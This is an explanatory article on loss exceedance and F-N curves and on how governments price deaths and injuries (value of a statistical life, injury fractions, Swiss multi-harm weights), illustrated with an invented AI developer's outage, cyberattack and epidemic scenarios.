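# Putting deaths and irreversible harm on a money scale in loss exceedance curves

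## What does a loss exceedance curve show, and why are deaths hard to place on it?

A loss exceedance curve shows the probability that losses over a period, usually a year, will reach or exceed each given amount. The size of the loss is on the horizontal axis and the probability is on the vertical axis, so the curve starts high on the left, where small losses are common, and falls to the right. Insurers use these curves to decide how much hurricane or earthquake risk to keep and how much to pass to reinsurers. Other companies use them to compare risks with one another and with the largest loss they are willing to bear. *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, an article from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and risk managers, gives an example for ransomware. If an attack happens, the chance of losing more than $20 million is 60%, more than $60 million is 20%, and more than $95 million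 is less than 10%. A dotted line on the graph marks what the organisation will tolerate.

The horizontal axis is nearly always in money. That works well enough for ransomware, but badly for a train crash or an epidemic, because the worst part of the loss is the deaths, which have no market price. An analyst has to choose a price for them, leave them off the curve, or draw a second curve.

### Building the curve

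The simplest construction starts from a list of possible events, each with a yearly probability and a loss. Put the events in order from the largest loss to the smallest and call their probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. If the events are independent, the chance that a year brings at least one event as costly as the i-th on the list is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pᵢ),

that is, one minus the chance that none of them happens. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, works this through for five grades of hurricane. The worst has a 0.3% yearly chance and a loss of 15 million, the next a 0.6% chance and a loss of 8 million, and so on down to a 4% chance of losing 1 million. The curve then stands at 0.3% for 15 million, 0.9% for 8 million and 8.7% for 1 million. (The paper defines exceedance as a loss strictly above each amount, but its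 table counts losses equal to the amount as well, which is the "reach or exceed" reading.) Actuaries often quote the reciprocal, the return period: a loss with a 0.3% yearly chance is a one-in-333-year loss.

Two medium-sized events in the same year can add up to a large loss, which the formula doesn't account for because it deals with single events. Insurers therefore keep two curves, an occurrence curve for the largest single loss in the year and an aggregate curve for the year's total. To estimate the total, analysts usually use a computer to simulate thousands of years with random events and add up each year's losses. They then rank the years from worst to best and divide each rank by the number of years. This gives the share of simulated years with losses at least that large, which is what the curve plots. Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve*, documentation from a company that sells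 such models to insurers, gives the example of a 10,000-year simulation, in which the worst loss has a probability of 0.01% and the second worst 0.02%.

An analyst has to total the losses within each simulated year before ranking the years. Verisk's *Combining Loss Metrics* warns against adding the loss that hurricanes have a 1% chance of exceeding to the matching figure for earthquakes and calling the sum the 1% loss for both together. Each point on an aggregate curve comes from one simulated year, and the hurricane and earthquake figures will seldom come from the same year. Likewise, an analyst who has only the finished curves for deaths and damage cannot merge them, because the curves do not record which deaths went with which damage.

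### The same curve with deaths on the axis

A loss exceedance curve can measure losses in units other than money. An F-N curve shows the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the frequency of N or more deaths, F, on the vertical axis. Frequency here means events per year, which for rare events is almost equal to the yearly probability. Engineers use F-N curves to describe how safe a particular facility is and, as the Norwegian research institute NGI notes, to state criteria for the risk that a society will tolerate. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, treats money as another choice of unit and calls the curve an "FD curve" when the horizontal axis shows damage in euros.

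The chapter's worked example has two accidents that cannot both happen in the same year. One kills 10 people and has a 1% yearly chance; the other kills 100 and has a 0.1% chance. The yearly probability is therefore 1.1% for 10 or more deaths and 0.1% for 100 or more. The area under the curve is the average number of deaths per year, here 0.2. The reason for drawing a curve is that the average alone does not distinguish many small accidents from one rare large one.

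An invented AI developer faces three independent scenarios each year. In scenario A, its service goes down and customers lose business. In scenario B, criminals use its model to carry out a cyberattack. In scenario C, someone uses its model to start an epidemic. The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real company's risk.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Economic damage | Deaths | Chance of at least this damage | Chance of at least this many deaths |
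|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | 10% | $0.2 billion | 0 | 11.0% | – |
| B: cyberattack | 1% | $1 billion | 60 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| C: epidemic | 0.1% | $500 billion | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 11.0% is the chance that at least one of the three events happens, or 1 − (0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999). The chance that the year's damage reaches $1 billion is 1 − (0.99 × 0.999), or 1.1%, because only B or C can cause that much. Only C can bring the damage to $500 billion. The aggregate curve has an extra step at $1.2 billion, for years in which the outage and the cyberattack both occur; the chance of losing at least that much is 0.2%. The F-N curve has no step for the outage because nobody dies in it.

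Averaged over many years, the developer's scenarios cause $530 million in losses and 100.6 deaths a year, and the epidemic accounts for nearly all of both. But the developer may well never see an epidemic. In nine years out of ten, none of the scenarios happens, and when one does, it is usually the outage.

### Two curves can disagree

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports both figures without converting the deaths to dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) also puts no dollar value on deaths. It charts the frequency of accidents by number of deaths and, separately, by dollars of property damage, meaning the cost of relocating people, cleaning up land and keeping contaminated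 food and water from the public.

The comparison with other hazards depended on whether harm was measured in deaths or dollars. Non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people, but only about 1,000 times more likely to do comparably large damage in dollars. Measuring harm in deaths avoids putting a price on them, but someone still has to decide which deaths to count. The deaths charts included only people who would die soon after an accident, because there were no matching figures for slower deaths from the other hazards.

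Hurricanes show the disagreement with real events. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* draws curves for the storms that struck the mainland United States, by deaths and then by cost. In 1900 the Galveston hurricane killed at least 8,000 people and did about $104 billion of damage, after an adjustment to the prices, population and wealth of 2010. In 2005 Katrina killed 1,200, and the year's costliest storms together did about $148 billion of damage on the same basis. Which was the worse year? By deaths it was 1900, by money 2005. (The percentages on these curves need care. The paper ranks only years with a storm on its lists, so the 3.1% it attaches to 8,000 deaths is one in 32 ranked years and not one in the 160 years of the record.)

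Drawing an exceedance curve requires ranking years by how bad they were, because the curve shows the chance of a year "at least this bad." Years can be ranked directly by dollars alone or deaths alone, but ranking them by both requires putting a dollar value on a death. Damage was about $44 billion higher in 2005 than in 1900, but 1900 had 6,800 more deaths, so 1900 was the worse year only if a death is valued at more than about $6.4 million. This comparison is rough, because the older damage is scaled up to reflect a richer and more crowded coast, while the older death toll is not adjusted.

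### Why people want a single curve anyway

The simplest reason to put deaths on a money scale is that the money for reducing risk comes out of one budget. Steve Poppe, in the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Lessons in Public Safety*, ran into this while modelling a crash like the 2015 Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia, which killed eight people and injured more than 200. Companies use the FAIR method to estimate losses from cyber incidents, usually in dollars. Poppe held that money could not adequately express loss of life, for "reasons emotional, philosophical, and political", so he ran two analyses in parallel, one in dollars and one in lives, and left the decision maker to weigh them against each other. That respects the objection, but whoever runs the railway still has to do the weighing, because they have to split one budget between the two risks.

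The hypothetical developer would face the same choice. Suppose it can afford to eliminate either the outage or the cyberattack, at equal cost. In an average year, the outage does $20 million of damage, while the cyberattack does $10 million and kills 0.6 people. The developer would eliminate the outage if it looked only at the damage curve, but the cyberattack if it valued a death at more than about $16.7 million. It would still have to choose if it declined to name a figure, and an onlooker could infer from its choice whether it valued a death at more or less than about $16.7 million.

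People also want to compare very different risks on one chart. The best-known example came from a risk study, begun in 1978, of the Tonen refinery in Japan, where more than 100 storage tanks stood on loose fill in an earthquake zone. Baecher (2023), in *Geotechnical Systems, Uncertainty, and Risk*, recounts that it was hard to explain risk to the owner as probability multiplied by consequence, so the team plotted the refinery against comparable facilities instead. This worked with the client and then with the regulators. The chart shows lives lost and dollars along the same axis. Read literally, the shared axis sets an exchange rate between them, though nobody seems to have meant it that way. Christian (2004), in *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability*, explains that some of the original references were about costs and others about lives, and advises engineers to use only one of the two scales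 in any given application.

Work on AI risk also tends toward measuring harm on a single scale, often money. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) urges developers to state the most risk they will accept in each domain, ideally as probabilities and severities, and mentions economic damage and lives as possible measures of severity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the expected economic damage per year from each cyberattack scenario. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), simulates a full distribution of risk, from which an exceedance curve follows directly. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies insurers' mathematics to AI catastrophes and gives each event a loss Z, a single non-negative number, so anyone who applies the model to a deadly event must first reduce the event to one number.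 *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts human extinction and a long depression on the same scale of economic impact in dollars.

### At what price, and whose loss?

A death can acquire a dollar figure in at least three ways, and they measure different things.

One way to put a death on a money scale is to count what the company would pay in settlements, court judgments and fines. Poppe's model includes such a payment, with a most likely value of $1 million per life, and the railway's simulated financial losses were closely correlated with the number of deaths. When Poppe set the payment to zero, the correlation weakened but did not disappear, because worse crashes also wreck more equipment.

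Another is what people would pay to avoid the risk. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one fewer expected death.

The remaining way is to look at what a law treats as equally serious. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California State Assembly specifies this damage as damage to or loss of property from a single incident. Scenario B, with 60 deaths and exactly $1 billion, exceeds the first threshold but not the second. Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,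 a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as an example of catastrophic harm, and the same division yields $100,000 per death.

The 200-fold gap between the three methods arises partly because they price a death differently and partly because they count different people's losses. A settlement is a loss to the company, whereas the value of a statistical life represents a loss to the people at risk, whether or not anyone compensates them. An own-loss curve counts only what the company would lose, while a societal-loss curve counts harm to everyone, whoever pays for it. The two curves can differ widely even before counting deaths. In scenario A, the $0.2 billion loss is mostly the customers' lost business, and the developer's share depends on its contracts.

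In scenario C, raising the price assigned to each death from $1 million to $10 million adds $900 billion to the loss on the societal curve. If the developer would already be bankrupt at the lower price, the same change adds nothing to the loss on its own curve.

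## Where does the official price of a life come from?

When a government weighs the cost of a safety rule against the deaths the rule would prevent, it usually prices those deaths at the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The VSL starts from what people would pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the chance of death.

Suppose that each of 100,000 people faces an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year and would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which now includes values up to 2025, gives this figure for 2025.

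Nobody in the example pays $14.2 million, and nobody knows whose death the money prevents. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of questions and answers from the US Environmental Protection Agency, does the same calculation with $100 per person. The agency adds that the result is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. It has proposed calling the measure the value of mortality risk instead and stating it in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. On that scale, $14.2 million per death becomes $14.20. That sounds much less like the price of a person, though the total benefit of any rule would be the same.

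The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance. By the same rule, she would pay $1.42 million to avoid a 1 in 10 chance, which is more than most people could raise. The department accepts that the assumption fails once the payment takes up a large part of someone's income, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price for small risks only. Most of the evidence also concerns deaths that occur one or a few at a time, so it does not establish what a mass-death event would cost.

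### Lost earnings

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts priced a death at what the victim would have earned, as a measure of the output that society lost. By that method, a pensioner's death costs nothing, and a lawyer's costs more than a cleaner's. The Department of Transportation's reason for abandoning the method is that people do not value their family and friends mainly for their earning power.

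Britain still reports the economic loss separately. HSE, the country's workplace safety regulator, puts the cost of a fatal accident at work at £2.264 million in 2025 prices in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. Financial costs (lost output, insurance, health care and administration) make up £570,000 of this, or about a quarter. The other £1.694 million is the "human cost", a money estimate of the loss of life itself.

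### Extra pay for dangerous jobs

No shop sells a 1 in 100,000 cut in the chance of death by itself. Economists look instead for markets in which safety comes bundled with something else, and most often they use the labour market, because employers have to pay more to fill riskier jobs. A typical study takes a large sample of workers and fits an equation of this kind:

ln(wᵢ) = a + b·pᵢ + c·qᵢ + d·Xᵢ + eᵢ

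Here wᵢ is the wage of worker i, pᵢ is the yearly number of deaths per 100,000 workers in jobs like theirs, and qᵢ is the rate of non-fatal injuries. Xᵢ stands for everything else the researcher can measure, such as education, experience and region, and eᵢ is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient b is the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more death per 100,000 workers. The VSL follows from it:

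VSL = b × yearly pay × 100,000.

If b is 0.002, a worker who earns $71,000 a year is paid another $142 a year for each extra death per 100,000 workers, and the VSL is $14.2 million. These inputs are invented to match the earlier example. The formula multiplies b by the wage and by 100,000, or 7.1 billion in this case, so a small error in b changes the VSL a lot.

Estimates of b can be wrong for several reasons. Deadly jobs are often also dirty, noisy or exhausting, and if the equation omits those features, b will include the extra pay for them and the VSL will be too high. Workers who can command high wages tend to use some of that advantage to get safer work, so a researcher who cannot measure their ability will see safe jobs paying well and underestimate the premium for danger. Random errors in the risk figures also tend to pull b towards zero.

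Better data have reduced some of these problems. The Department of Transportation relies on studies that use a US government census of fatal injuries at work, which counts every death and classifies it by industry and occupation. Some of the studies follow the same people as they change jobs, so that differences between workers no longer distort the comparison. But the method still assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. They may not know, or they may know better than the researcher, who has only industry averages.

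The final number depends a lot on the department's judgement about which studies to use. In 2013 it had 15 wage studies that used the census, and it excluded six. Three had no estimate for the whole workforce, one measured risk by occupation alone, and two had results that the department considered implausibly high, at about $22 million and $36 million. The remaining nine ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million, with an average of $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. If the department had averaged all 12 studies that had an estimate for the whole workforce, the result would have been about $12.4 million.

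### Purchases and surveys

Other researchers study what people spend on smoke detectors, bicycle helmets or safer cars. The price of a helmet shows only that the buyer thought it worth at least that much, and buyers also care about comfort and style. Using a seat belt is free once the car has one, so the researcher has to put a value on the few seconds it takes and the discomfort of wearing it. Car purchases are somewhat better evidence, because safety equipment has a visible price and comes in many grades.

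In a survey, a researcher describes a risk and asks whether the respondent would pay a given price to reduce it. The researcher can state the risk exactly and study hazards for which no market exists, but respondents do not actually have to pay.

The Department of Transportation points out that the amounts people give in surveys also often fail to rise in proportion to the risk. If people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk and the same $100 to remove a 5 in 100,000 risk, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second a VSL of $2 million, so the VSL depends on which risk the researcher asked about.

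### Pooling the studies

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, recently combined all these kinds of evidence in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many separate studies. *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL* describes the data. A search for studies from January 2009 to January 2024 found 1,561 records, of which 156 qualified. Adding two older databases and removing extreme outliers gave 3,963 estimates from 276 studies, with a mean of $7.8 million and a median of $5.0 million in 2022 dollars.

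Estimates based on wages and purchases averaged $8.4 million, and those based on surveys averaged $7.1 million. These averages are close for such different methods, partly because of how outliers were treated. The OECD dropped only 1.4% of the estimates from the newer surveys, which cut their mean from $60 million to $7.3 million. About 2.5% of all the estimates were zero or negative, implying that people would pay nothing for safety or would pay to be in danger. The OECD kept these because discarding them would have raised the average.

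A wage premium reflects willingness to accept, the least a worker would take to bear a risk, whereas the surveys measure willingness to pay. Researchers often find that willingness to accept is larger, and the OECD did not correct for the difference.

The OECD based its recommended values on only the newer studies, gave more weight to the more precise estimates and adjusted the results for income. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* gives a mean value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million for OECD members. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world as a whole.

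### Current official values

The US transport value rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 without any new evidence on what people will pay for safety. Each year the Department of Transportation takes the 2012 figure and updates it for prices and real income:

VSL_T = VSL₀ × (P_T ÷ P₀) × (I_T ÷ I₀)^ε

P is the consumer price index, I is median weekly earnings after inflation, and the subscripts mark the original year (0) and the new one (T). The exponent ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose by 3.23% and real earnings by 1.79%. With an elasticity of 1, the formula gives $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or $9.6 million. Inflation accounts for most of the increase since 2012. The department used an elasticity of 0.55 until 2013 and has used 1 since, although estimates from some newer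 wage studies are closer to 1.5.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same number. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for deaths in 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. The central value began as roughly the midpoint of the range in a literature review, so "central" does not mean that HHS found it the most likely. An academic review by Kniesner (2019) put American estimates at around $10 million in 2017 dollars, close to the transport department's $10.2 million for that year.

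The EPA's default price of a life is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their study. It comes from 26 studies that the agency reviewed in the 1990s, 21 of them about wages. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) gives the recent figure as roughly $11.7 million. It is a news report on the agency's decision to stop pricing the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone.

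| Source | Value per death | Prices of | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | US transport rules and investments |
| HHS | $14.1 million (range $6.6–21.5 million) | 2025 | US health rules, deaths in 2026 |
| EPA | $7.4 million before updating | 2006 | US pollution rules |
| HSE | £2.264 million | 2025 | British workplace safety, including £570,000 of financial costs |
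| OECD, for the United States | $8.5 million | 2022 | starting point for policy studies |
| OECD, for the world | $2.7 million | 2022 | starting point for policy studies |

The British value is about $3 million at 2025 exchange rates, roughly a fifth of the American one. Incomes differ by much less, so most of the gap presumably comes from the choice of studies and methods. Values also differ within a single country. For 2022, the Department of Transportation's value was $12.5 million, while the OECD's figure for the United States in the same year's dollars is $8.5 million.

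The choice of official value can change whether the invented AI developer eliminates the outage or the cyberattack. It would eliminate the outage at the central US values, but the cyberattack at the high HHS value, which is above the threshold of about $16.7 million per death where the decision switches.

The Department of Transportation cautions against giving the VSL a known probability distribution, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate one. A computer would need such a distribution to draw a different VSL for each simulated year, as it does for the size of a hurricane. The department's analysts instead repeat the calculation with a lower and a higher value, which were $5.4 million and $13.4 million in 2015 dollars. Applying this to an exceedance curve would mean plotting it three times, using the standard VSL, the lower value and the higher value.

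### Injuries as fractions of a death

Few studies measure what people would pay to avoid particular injuries, and most of those deal with an average injury that makes someone miss at least a day of work. The Department of Transportation therefore prices injuries as fractions of the VSL. It starts from quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in perfect health as one and a year in worse health as less than one. Researchers estimate what share of a victim's remaining QALYs each kind of injury takes away, and average the results within each of six grades of severity. The right-hand column below shows the department's 2016 fractions multiplied by the 2025 VSL.

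| Severity | Fraction of a death | Value at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

An analyst applies one fraction per person, based on that person's worst injury. The same fractions can turn injuries into "equivalent fatalities" without converting them to money. If all 200 injuries in the 2015 Philadelphia derailment had been moderate, they would have counted as 9.4 deaths, more than the eight actual deaths. The department asks analysts to report deaths and injuries both separately and together, partly because the two sets of values rest on different methods.

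The fractions cover only the loss of health. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, from the US truck and bus safety regulator, adds medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs. *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries*, from the National Safety Council, an American safety charity, also combines economic costs with lost quality of life. Its figures for 2024 are $14.4 million for a death on the road and $1.17 million for a disabling injury, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

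### Children and the elderly

The Department of Transportation and the EPA use the same VSL whatever the victim's age. A common objection is that a child loses many more years than someone of 85. HHS allows for this in a limited way, by dividing the VSL into a value per year of life. Kearsley starts from a 40-year-old, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. At a discount rate of 3%, which gives later years less weight, those 40.7 years count as 23.1. Dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per year.

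At that price, someone with exactly ten years left would be valued at about $5.2 million, and a child with 75 years left at about $18 million. The child's value is only about 30% higher than the 40-year-old's because the extra years are far in the future. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) restricts the related value per QALY to a sensitivity test when a rule mainly affects the very young or the very old. A sensitivity test repeats the analysis under a different assumption to see whether the conclusion changes.

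The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and cots, went further. In April 2024 it adopted guidance that set the value for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure, also for use in sensitivity tests. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the commission objected that the doubling rested on only four surveys, some of which were of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando. The surveys covered deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, whereas the commission deals with dangerous products. It also thought it absurd for a person's value to halve when they turn 18.

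The commission also worried that a higher value for children would look like a way to make its preferred rules pass. It argued that it could still give priority to protecting children if it did so openly and kept the preference out of the arithmetic. That seems right about honesty, but using a single value for all ages is also a moral choice, because it treats losing five years of life as equal to losing 75.

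Lower values for older people have also failed to gain acceptance. In 2003 the EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution, and US agencies stopped using such discounts after a public outcry. The OECD also advises against adjusting for age because it considers the evidence too weak.

### Rich and poor countries

Income changes the VSL far more than age does. People with less money will pay less for the same cut in risk, so a VSL based on willingness to pay will be lower in a poor country. The OECD recommends scaling its values in proportion to national income per head, which is an income elasticity of 1. This gives $19.2 million for a death in Luxembourg and about $240,000 for one in Tanzania, a ratio of 80 to 1. The elasticity is uncertain. An elasticity of 0.5 would lower Luxembourg's figure to $12.1 million, and one of 1.5 would lower Tanzania's to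 $127,000.

In 1995 this practice caused a bitter dispute in the UN's climate panel. Economists writing a chapter on the costs of climate change had valued deaths in poor countries at a small fraction of deaths in rich ones. Delegates from developing countries objected, and the panel's summary for policymakers recorded that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

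Economists can reasonably defend using a lower value of life in poorer countries when a country is spending its own money. If Tanzania priced its road deaths at the American value, it would spend money on guard rails that its citizens would rather spend on food or schools. The defence is much weaker when people in one country impose a risk on people in another. The victims are willing to pay less for safety because they are poor, and the lower price makes it cheaper to endanger them.

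Official practice is inconsistent. The Department of Transportation raises its VSL as Americans grow richer but ignores differences in income between Americans, partly for what it calls policy reasons. The OECD accepts that a single value may be appropriate for a close group of countries, such as the European Union, or for a cross-border problem, such as climate change. The link with income is also looser than the formula implies, since the OECD's values for the United States and the European Union are almost equal although Americans have considerably higher incomes.

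A developer whose model people use worldwide would have to choose between national values and a single world value before drawing a societal-loss curve. At the OECD's national values, the 60 deaths in the cyberattack scenario would add $510 million to the loss if the victims were American and $14.4 million if they were Tanzanian. At the single world value, they would add $162 million wherever the victims lived.

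## How are deaths, injuries and damage to society added into one loss figure?

Once an analyst has chosen the unit values, the money figures for one death, one injury or one day without drinking water, the rest is multiplication and addition. The order of the steps still matters, because the analyst has to convert harms to money inside each simulated year, before ranking the years. The procedure is:

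1. Draw the events that happen in one simulated year.
2. For each event, draw the deaths, the injuries of each grade, the economic damage and any other harms. Draw them together, so that a bad epidemic brings both many deaths and a deep recession.
3. Multiply each harm by its unit value and add the results. The sum is the event's aggregated damage.
4. Add up the events in the year.
5. Repeat for thousands of years, rank the yearly totals and plot the curve.

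In symbols, the aggregated damage L of one event is

L = D + v₁n₁ + v₂n₂ + … + vₖnₖ,

where D is the damage that is already in money, each n is a count of some harm (deaths, say) and each v is the unit value of that harm. D and the counts differ from one event to the next, but the unit values stay the same throughout. An analyst who saves D and the counts for every simulated year can later change a unit value and redraw the curve without running the simulation again.

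### The developer's losses at $14.2 million per death

Here are the invented AI developer's three scenarios at the US transport department's value for 2025.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Economic damage | Value of deaths | Aggregated damage | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | 10% | $0.2 billion | 0 | $0.2 billion | $20 million |
| B: cyberattack | 1% | $1 billion | $0.85 billion | $1.85 billion | $18.5 million |
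| C: epidemic | 0.1% | $500 billion | $1.42 trillion | $1.92 trillion | $1.92 billion |

Including the deaths raises the average yearly loss from $530 million to $1.96 billion, 98% of which comes from the epidemic. The steps on the curve move to the right, the cyberattack's from $1 billion to $1.85 billion and the epidemic's from $500 billion to $1.92 trillion. Their heights stay the same, because putting a money value on deaths does not change the probability of any event.

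The next table repeats the calculation with half and double the value of a statistical life (VSL).

| | $7.1 million per death | $14.2 million | $28.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the cyberattack | $1.43 billion | $1.85 billion | $2.70 billion |
| Loss in the epidemic | $1.21 trillion | $1.92 trillion | $3.34 trillion |
| Average yearly loss | $1.24 billion | $1.96 billion | $3.39 billion |
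| Epidemic's share of the average | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Costlier on average, outage or cyberattack | outage | outage | cyberattack |
| Chance of losing $2 billion or more in a year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The epidemic is by far the largest risk at all three prices, and would still account for 94% of the average loss if deaths were valued at zero. The developer can therefore see which scenario matters most without an exact VSL, but needs one to decide how much to spend. A safeguard that ruled out the epidemic would be worth up to $1.21 billion a year at the lowest price and $3.34 billion at the highest.

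The bottom row of the table is the most sensitive to the price per death. Suppose the developer will tolerate at most a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 billion. At $14.2 million per death, the loss from the cyberattack is just under $2 billion, so a year with the cyberattack reaches that figure only if the outage happens too, and the developer is well within its limit. Above about $16.7 million per death, the cyberattack reaches $2 billion by itself and the developer is over the limit. A small change in the price per death can therefore greatly change the probability of reaching a given loss.

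The effect of changing the VSL is easier to predict for a single event or an average. If deaths make up a share s of the total, multiplying the VSL by k multiplies the total by 1 + s(k − 1). Deaths are 74% of the epidemic's loss, so doubling the VSL raises that loss by 74%. Real estimates can depend on the VSL almost as heavily. In *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*, Newman and Noy (2023) estimated those costs at $143 billion a year, with deaths making up 63%. Half the VSL would give about $98 billion, and double the VSL would give about $233 billion.

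### Switzerland's twelve kinds of harm

The Swiss government has used a method of this kind since 2012, and it covers many harms besides deaths and property damage. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes the 2025 edition, which covers 44 hazards, from hailstorms to armed conflict. For each hazard, officials write a scenario of "major" intensity, meaning an event of national significance. Six to 25 experts then meet to estimate the harm. For most kinds of harm, each expert writes down a figure before hearing the others. Those with the lowest and highest figures explain their reasons, and the group tries to agree.

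The experts estimate 12 kinds of harm, which the office chose based partly on what the Swiss constitution protects. Each kind has a "marginal cost", roughly what society would spend to reduce the harm by one unit.

| Harm | Unit | Francs per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | person | 7.4 million |
| Injuries and illness | person | 500,000 if life-threatening, 50,000 if serious, 1,500 if minor |
| People needing help | person-day | 250 |
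| Damaged ecosystems | km² for one year | 330,000 |
| Lost assets and cost of the response | franc | 1 |
| Lost economic output | franc | 1 |
| Supply failures | person-day | 500 for essentials such as water, 50 for electricity, 5 for rail travel |
| Public disorder | person-day | 500 |
| Violated territory | severity class | 870 million to 87 billion |
| Damaged cultural heritage | severity class | 27 million to 87 billion |
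| Damaged national reputation | severity class | 27 million to 87 billion |
| Lost trust in government | severity class | 27 million to 87 billion |

The price of a death, about $9 million at 2025 exchange rates, comes from a study of willingness to pay. The evidence for some of the other prices is thinner. The office admits that there is no scientific basis for counting a day without electricity as a tenth of a day without water, and says it arrived at the weights by using the method. At these prices, a day of public disorder affecting a million people counts as a loss of 500 million francs, the same as 68 deaths.

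Territory, heritage, reputation and trust have no natural unit, so the experts choose from a list of written descriptions. For trust in government, the mildest is a few days of critical press coverage and hostile social media posts. The description three-quarters of the way up the scale is considerable damage lasting several weeks, with nationwide mass demonstrations and long strikes. The worst is a lasting and perhaps irreversible loss of trust, in which people start to organise public life themselves and vigilante groups form.

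The office then takes the price from its eight-class scale for lost assets. Weeks of mass demonstrations and strikes fall in class six. On the asset scale, class six covers losses of 5 to 15 billion francs, with a geometric mean of √(5 × 15), or about 8.7 billion. The office therefore counts the unrest as a loss of about 8.7 billion francs, the same as about 1,200 deaths.

This is a weak way to price trust. The 8.7 billion francs depends on someone's decision to match those demonstrations with that band of asset losses, and nobody asked the Swiss what they would pay to avoid losing trust. Each class is priced at about three times the one below, so if two experts differ by one class, their prices differ by a factor of about three. The scale also stops at a top class, so even a permanent collapse of trust adds no more than 87 billion francs. The method does at least make these judgements visible,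 and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

### The diagram in francs

The office plots each hazard as a point. The horizontal axis shows aggregated damage in francs, and the vertical axis shows how often the scenario occurs, as "once in x years". Both axes are logarithmic, meaning equal distances represent equal multiples, so a forest fire and a pandemic fit on the same chart.

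This is close to a loss exceedance curve but differs in two ways. Each point gives the frequency of one scenario, whereas an exceedance curve gives the frequency of that much damage or more. The scenarios also leave out the milder and more extreme versions of each hazard, so adding up their frequencies from the costliest downwards would still give an incomplete curve. The office accepts this because it wants the analysis for emergency planning. It considers small everyday events of little relevance to civil protection and thinks the most extreme ones would distort priorities without helping anyone prepare.

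The other difference concerns deliberate harm. The office thinks nobody can give a reliable frequency for 11 of the 44 hazards, including terrorism, cyberattacks and war, because attackers change their plans and there are too few past cases. Instead, it scores their plausibility from 1 to 5 and plots them on a separate diagram. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) rates its cyberattack scenario, a months-long campaign against several sectors, as only "somewhat plausible", although single attacks already happen regularly. The invented developer's cyberattack is deliberate, and its epidemic could be too. Under the Swiss approach, such events would have a loss in money but no probability, so they could not appear on an exceedance curve.

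The office also discusses risk aversion, the tendency to give very large disasters more weight than the size of the damage would justify. It regards this as a social norm that readers should bear in mind when interpreting the results. The list of marginal costs contains no multiplier for large events, yet the discussion of uncertainty refers to "risk aversion factors used here" without stating any.

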